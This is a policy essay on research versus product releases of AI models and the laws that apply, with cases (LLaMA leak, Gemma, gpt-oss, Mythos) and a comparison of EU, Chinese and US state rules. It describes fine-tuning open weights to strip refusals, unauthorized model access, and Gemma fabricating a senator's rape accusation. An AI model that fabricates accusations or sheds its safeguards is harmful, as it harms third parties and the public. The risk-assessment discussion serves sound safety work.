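OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days and, by one outside estimate, 100 million a month by January. Members of the general public used it, including children and people in distress. In February OpenAI began selling subscriptions. OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT but never did, so nobody knows how well withdrawing it would have worked once so many people relied on it.

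Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, only to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reported that about a week after Meta began taking requests, a member of the forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the smallest and largest versions. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. Although no known catastrophe followed and outsiders did a great deal of useful work with LLaMA, Meta could no longer limit who used it.

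That March, Stanford researchers used the smallest LLaMA to build a chatbot called Alpaca and opened a demo. They closed it within about ten days, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. They could do this because the demo ran on their own servers, but their explanation also supports the critics' point that research models lack a product's protections.

A developer has little time to correct a mistake after publishing weights. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and posted it elsewhere. Microsoft's standard was high enough in this case, but a required test only helps if someone checks that it has been done before the upload.

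Google's open model Gemma harmed someone who wasn't using it. When asked whether US Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma invented an accusation and links to fake news articles. Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for developers. The company said Gemma wasn't meant to answer consumers' factual questions and kept it available to developers through an API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

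Blackburn was not satisfied. In a letter quoted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she argued that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's consumer model, didn't invent accusations when asked the same question. Her demand that Google shut down its models until it can control them goes too far, but she is right that the removal closed only one way of reaching Gemma. The case also exposes a gap in the argument about informed users. Knowing that a model makes things up may protect a developer from its mistakes, but it doesn't protect the people the model makes false claims about.

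The closest parallel to LLaMA in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. In April the company announced that a limited number of companies would test it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum gained access the same day. According to Fortune (2026), they got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune added on 23 April that they still had access but had not used the model for attacks. Anthropic's access restrictions were no better than Meta's at keeping people out on the first day. But the intruders were using a hosted model, not a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out once it found them.

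### Judging open weights as others may alter them

An attacker can alter an openly released model, so the developer can't rely on tests of the published version alone. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless data eroded a model's safety behaviour. An open release therefore needs a worst-case assessment of what the model could do after someone has deliberately altered it.

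OpenAI carried out the best-known assessment of this kind before releasing gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company assessed absolute risk by asking whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. It assessed marginal risk by asking whether releasing that model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

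In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then trained copies of gpt-oss, which they never released, to comply with dangerous requests and to do as well as possible at biology or hacking.

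On one test about creating biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy scored above the approximate expert level of 20 percent. Testing only the published model would have revealed nothing about its knowledge of the subject.

The other results were more reassuring. The altered copy still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the outside group SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1. Extra training in hacking made little difference, and no version could complete a hacking exercise on a practice network without hints. OpenAI's internal advisory group concluded that the model had not reached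 High in any of these areas.

This is fairly strong evidence, because OpenAI used its own training methods, which are better than most attackers'. But OpenAI was judging its own release, and the weights will still be available years later, when attackers can use methods that nobody had in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve.

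"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares gpt-oss with other models in a way that is biased in both directions. The comparison uses an altered gpt-oss but unaltered versions of the other open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous. It also uses o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get through jailbreaks, which understates the relative risk of gpt-oss. A real attacker using o3 has to get past OpenAI's monitoring and may lose access, so the same ability is more useful in open weights.

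The Apertus reviewers did a smaller assessment of this kind in 2026 by testing copies of their model with refusals removed. Tse and colleagues would go further and have developers of open models respond to signs of dangerous ability earlier than developers of closed models do. This wider margin is sensible because a developer of closed models can still add safeguards if it has misjudged the risk. The margin also matters more as open models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

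Developers would like to build permanent protections into a model's weights. Casper and colleagues find some promise in leaving whole fields of dangerous science out of the training data, though halving some of the biology data for gpt-oss had little visible effect. Leaving out data doesn't seem to give lasting protection against simpler tendencies such as toxicity, so developers can't rely on it to make a model permanently kind to people in distress.

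The OpenAI assessment didn't cover everyday harm, which may result from well-meant changes to a model. Somebody building a companion app might train an open model to be warm and devoted, and unintentionally weaken its response to a suicidal user. The model's developer could test for this by training a similar companion and repeating its mental health tests on it. That would cost far less than the biology work, and a university group could do it.

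### When small increases add up

The marginal-risk argument is flawed because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a single assessment can't show how risk accumulates. If every new open model makes an attack 5 percent more likely to succeed than the last one did, no single release looks important, but after 15 releases the likelihood has roughly doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08).

Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. In practice, a developer needs a ceiling on absolute risk that doesn't move when competitors release something. OpenAI's first question provided one for gpt-oss, although the company can change its own thresholds. When others have already published similar models, low marginal risk is a good reason not to spend months testing a model below the ceiling, but a weak excuse for releasing one above it.

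### Consent when a demo collects conversations

Visitors to a research demo face two risks. The model may say something harmful, and the team may keep what visitors say. BlenderBot 3's visitors had to accept that it was for research and entertainment and was likely to make untrue or offensive statements. They also had to promise not to provoke it on purpose. These terms were reasonable preparation for a rude answer but not for becoming attached to the bot, and the promise shifted some responsibility from Meta to its users.

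A team needs separate permission to keep conversations. It should ask individually about storing a conversation, training a model on it and publishing it, because a person might agree to the first and refuse the last. People who refuse training or publication should still be able to use the demo. The team should also say how long people have to change their minds, since deleting a record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

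Published conversations are as hard to recall as published model weights. In August 2006, AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 people for researchers to study, with numbers in place of names. Reporters identified one woman from her searches within days. AOL took the files down, but other people had already copied them. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal more than searches, and they often contain details about friends and relatives who never agreed to share them.

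Universities usually require an ethics board to approve research involving people. A company running a public demo often needs no outside approval, even when it collects the same data for the same purpose. A board would ask questions that safety tests don't cover, such as who will take part, whether they can withdraw, and whether the knowledge likely to be gained justifies the risk to them. It would also ask what happens if someone says they want to die. A team that lets people use its demo anonymously can't contact them afterwards, so it needs a way to respond during the conversation, such as interrupting the chat with a message that gives a crisis line. Companies could ask an independent board to review their demos, especially if they intend to publish the conversations.

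### What purpose should change

The purpose of a release should affect which faults are acceptable. Suppose a team trains a chatbot to reinforce delusions reliably so that it can study why chatbots do this. Nobody should sell this model, but other researchers would need it because of its fault. The team could reasonably let 20 laboratories use it through the team's own servers. Purpose should also affect what the team documents, since scientists need to know how the team trained the model, while customers mainly need to know what not to use it for.

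The same purpose wouldn't justify a public chat page, because the team's research goals wouldn't make the model any less dangerous to visitors. How much testing and monitoring a release needs should depend on how many people will use it and who they are. By that measure, ChatGPT needed the safety assurances of a product within a week of its launch. Developers can't always foresee such growth, but they can limit sign-ups to a hosted demo and decide beforehand to meet the standard for a product if they go past that limit.

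How much a developer must know before a release should depend on whether the release can be undone. A team hosting a demo can start with modest evidence because it can read the logs and take the demo down if something goes wrong. Published weights can't be recalled, so a team releasing them has to do nearly all its checking first, including tests of altered copies. Casper and colleagues recommend research into releasing open models in stages, with limited access first so that developers can look for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. For most university models, a few months of hosted access before publishing the weights would delay other people's research a little and might reveal a fault while the team could still fix it for everyone.

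A model's capabilities should limit its release, whether for research or as a product. A developer shouldn't send out the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, even to approved scientists, because weights can leak, as LLaMA's did within about a week. A model far weaker than those already available doesn't need an expensive search for weapons knowledge. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that even the ten most downloaded open models differ too much in capability and risk for a single rule. A small university chatbot might need almost no testing for catastrophic misuse, but it would still need careful testing of what it says to someone who is thinking about suicide.

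## What the law requires of research releases and products

A release that a team calls research can still be subject to the same legal duties as a product. Most laws on dialogue models impose duties when a particular event occurs, such as placing a model on the market or offering a service to the public. The developer's purpose matters only where a law makes an exception for it. The events that trigger duties vary from place to place, so a web demo can be exempt in one country and regulated in another.

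### The EU: placing a model on the market

The European Union's AI Act has two exclusions that researchers can use. The first covers models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It clearly covers a chatbot that psychologists build to study loneliness and use only in their studies, but not a model that its developer also sells.

The second exclusion covers research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market, even if the developer plans to sell it later. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. To test a high-risk system this way, such as software that screens job applicants, the tester needs a plan, official approval and the participants' informed consent, and has to stop after six months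 unless it gets an extension. A general chatbot isn't usually high-risk, so a public trial of one falls under the Act's ordinary rules instead.

Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Examples in the Commission's guidelines include an API, a download from a public repository, a chat page and a mobile app. A company's free "research preview" would therefore normally count. It is less certain whether a university's release would. Under EU guidance on product law, non-profit bodies can act commercially, and whether they do is judged case by case, taking into account how regularly they supply the product and what they intend.

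The Act's duties for models apply only to general-purpose ones. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A common estimate of the operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

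6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

That is about seven times the threshold, so a well-equipped university can easily exceed it. The same model trained on 2 trillion tokens would fall just below it. A team that only fine-tunes someone else's model usually does not take on the duties, because under the guidelines it counts as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

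The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and evaluate it, including with adversarial tests. Below that threshold, the Act's rules for models require documentation and a copyright policy but no safety tests.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendments postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems and, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains, added new prohibited practices. They did not change the research exclusions. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties still took effect on 2 August.

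One of these duties, specific to chatbots, requires providers to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It applies to open-source chatbots too. A related duty requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, but newer ones did not get this extra time.

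### How a research-only licence can add duties

The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork. *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide by the accountancy firm BDO, says this is because open models can promote research and innovation and ensure transparency. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, charge nothing for them, and let people use, change and share the model freely. The law firm Freshfields calls these conditions stringent. A model with systemic risk can't qualify.

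A research-only licence fails this test because it stops people from using the model freely. The law firm Slaughter and May lists as other examples non-commercial licences and licences that require separate permission once a product exceeds a certain number of users.

The licence might help the developer show that the model has a purely scientific purpose, in which case the Act wouldn't apply to it. But the licence can't prove this by itself. Cohere, for example, published the weights of Command R+ for non-commercial use in 2024 while selling access to the same model. A company that does this with a new model today would struggle to claim that research was its sole purpose. It would then have more duties than if it had let everyone use the weights.

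| Duty in the EU, for a general-purpose model without systemic risk | Fully open licence | Research-only licence, if the research exclusion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
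| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

This is awkward for safety, because a developer that tries to keep an immature model out of products may have to do more paperwork than one that lets anybody put it into an app for children. The difference has some logic, since other firms get less from a model they can't use commercially. But avoiding these documents is a poor reason for a cautious university to switch to a fully open licence, because the extra work is modest and the licence would permit the uses the university was worried about.

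### China: offering a service to the public

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The exclusion has no size limit, so a Beijing laboratory can train and study a very powerful chatbot without filing anything under these rules.

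If a chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the laboratory needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before opening it to the public. In practice, this covers public chatbots generally. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard with the 90 percent pass mark, sets out the tests. A firm building a service on a model someone else has already filed can usually use a simpler registration. Providers must also take steps against over-reliance and addiction among minors.

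The Measures don't define "the public". They probably don't cover an invitation-only trial with 20 academics, but they probably do cover a demo with open sign-up, whatever its purpose. If a university publishes a model's weights, then on an ordinary reading the duties fall on whoever uses those weights to run a public chatbot, not on the university.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. The draft required services to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide. It also required a safety assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, regardless of how powerful the model was.

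### Three American states: deploying a frontier model

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most powerful models. They apply to developers that train a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and place extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The compute threshold is a thousand times the EU's for a general-purpose model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed it today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

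All three laws define deployment almost identically. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model by letting outsiders use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Releasing open weights and offering a paid service both count as deployment, but giving access primarily for developing or evaluating the model does not. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version passed by the state Senate, also excludes access given primarily for researching the model.

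A developer can therefore let outside red teamers attack an unreleased model without this counting as deployment. Letting a scientist use the model to design chemistry experiments is different, because that research isn't about the model. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 for selected companies could have qualified for the exception or not, depending on whether the companies were mainly testing the model or using it to defend their networks. A "research preview" for the general public would be hard to fit into the exception, since most visitors come to use the model rather than evaluate it.

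| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| University exemption | None | Accredited colleges and universities in the state, for academic AI research | None |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
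| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028, for large developers |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In December 2026, only California's law is in force. Illinois's duty to file a disclosure statement with the state and its whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

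New York's exemption for universities matters little at present because hardly any university could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. If a training chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. The exemption also doesn't cover universities outside New York, even if people in New York use their models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such exemption. It also notes that the final version of New York's law, unlike an earlier one, doesn't cover distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

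A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists seven items: a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue could provide all of these without testing its model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. California and Illinois require the same, and a system card can serve as the report in all three states.

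Nobody has to approve this report, and a developer may publish it on the day of release. The laws also let the developer decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. But a large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. In 2025, xAI released a model that missed its own published limit. The state could now take a company to court for doing this if the model were large enough and the limit concerned catastrophic risk. A company can reduce its legal risk by publishing no figures, since it is harder to prove that it has broken a vague promise.

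The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed its framework and the law, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor can therefore find that a developer has fully complied with a weak framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

These laws cover little of the harm a model can cause through conversation. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve weapons, serious crimes committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that encouraged 60 people to kill themselves in 60 separate conversations.

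### California's rules for companion chatbots

California regulates these harms in a separate law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to people in the state, whatever the size of the company or the model. A companion chatbot gives human-like answers and can meet a person's social needs by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or internal research. A public research demo isn't internal, so it isn't exempt if the bot works as a companion.

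The operator of a companion chatbot must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. For users it knows to be minors, it must always disclose this, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

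The most important duty is to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. An operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without this protocol. It is therefore a condition of release, and few such conditions concern what a chatbot says in conversation. But the law sets no minimum success rate, so if a protocol recognised only half of the users who need a referral, a court would have to decide whether that was good enough.

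People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The New York and Illinois frontier laws do not create this right and leave enforcement mainly to the state.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Businesses had duties not to deceive their customers and to take reasonable care long before legislators wrote rules for chatbots. Florida relied on these duties when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state accuses them of failing to test ChatGPT adequately, failing to warn people of its dangers, and falsely claiming that its safety testing is adequate. The state is suing for negligence and under its consumer protection law.

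The main evidence about testing concerns the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. According to Florida, OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a rival release from Google and cut months of testing to one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them personally. Florida also quotes an employee who said colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

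If this is true, it reflects badly on OpenAI, but it may not prove what Florida needs. By the complaint's own account, the team that called its testing "squeezed" assesses catastrophic risks. Several more months of testing whether the model would help with biological weapons might have revealed nothing about how it treats a suicidal teenager. Florida would have to show that adequate tests would have found the fault, and that fixing it would have prevented the harm. The argument is easier to make for harm that followed the April 2025 update, because OpenAI has admitted that its review included no test for flattery.

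Florida's complaint also disputes the argument for gradual release. It quotes Altman saying in 2025 that developers learn to build safe systems by deploying them "while the stakes are relatively low", and responds that the stakes were not low for the people harmed.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They say the risks were foreseeable and the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT was adequately tested, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also accuse it of failing to disclose known risks. The states rely on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, a claim that OpenAI endangered residents' health (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*,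 2026). They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works.

OpenAI says it has protections for young users that many other products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said that "no system can be perfect" and called for industry-wide policies. Both points are reasonable, but neither addresses whether its earlier tests were adequate. Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may predate the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August. The newer protections could therefore affect what a court orders OpenAI to change without excusing what happened before.

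These remain allegations, but they show developers what a court might examine. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model might advise users on committing crimes when given unsafe input, and Florida now cites this as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Leaving such admissions out of system cards, as lawyers may now want to do, would be a mistake because hiding a known fault would strengthen a claim that the company had failed to warn people. A technical report is a weak warning because few users read it, so a developer would do better to put the same information in the product, where users will see it.

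The penalties could be much larger than under the frontier laws. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion, but it might count far fewer violations.

Consumer protection law can apply to research releases too. Florida's law covers providing or distributing anything of value "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise", and it includes non-profit organisations. The state argues that OpenAI receives valuable data from users as well as money, and the same argument could apply to a free demo that collects conversations. If a research team has stated plainly what it didn't test, it has a good defence against a claim of deception. That defence is weaker against a claim of negligence, particularly if the team knew that vulnerable people were using the demo.

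The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective software, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts open weights may therefore be exempt, but a company that builds a product with them is not.

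### One model released three ways

The developer of the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens could be a university that posts the weights, a company that opens a web demo to 500 visitors, or a company that sells the model as a companion app.

| Rules | University's weights | Company's limited demo | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the model | None if research is the sole purpose or the release isn't commercial; otherwise they depend on the licence | Probably the full documentation duties | The full documentation duties |
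| EU duty to disclose that the chatbot is AI | Falls on whoever builds a chatbot with the weights | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious |
| China's filing duty, if people there can use it | Falls on whoever offers a public service | Probably, if the public can sign up | Yes |
| Frontier laws of the three American states | No, the model is too small | No, the model is too small | No, the model is too small |
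| California's SB 243 | No, the university runs no chatbot | Yes, if it works as a companion | Yes |
| Consumer protection and negligence claims | Possible but less likely | Possible, especially if visitors come to harm | The most exposed |

The university can reduce its duties most by deciding early who the model is for. If it wants other scientists to study the model, it can share the weights with them under a research licence, record that purpose and rely on the research exclusion. If it wants anyone to be able to build on the model, it should use a fully open licence and prepare the copyright policy and training summary. It would be risky to post the weights publicly and rely on a research-only licence to keep the release outside the Act.

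The small size of the company's demo makes little difference, because neither the EU's disclosure duty nor SB 243 exempts a service with only 500 users. Limiting the demo to invited testers in the United States would avoid the European and Chinese rules, and removing the bot's memory of earlier conversations might take it outside SB 243. The company could also keep the model inside its laboratory until it is ready for the public, but would then learn less about how people use the model.

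The app has the most duties under these statutes, but only one of them, California's protocol, deals directly with suicidal users. A company that sold the app only in New York would have no equivalent duty under the RAISE Act, because the model is about 140 times too small. The Act also wouldn't cover the company if it built the app on another developer's model, however large. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

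The same division of duties applies if the app company downloads the university's weights. In the EU, the university remains the provider of the model, if the AI Act applies to it at all, and the company becomes the provider of the chatbot. The company has to tell users that they are talking to AI, and in California it needs a suicide-prevention protocol before the first conversation. It can't rely on the university's model card for this, because the protocol has to work in the app itself.
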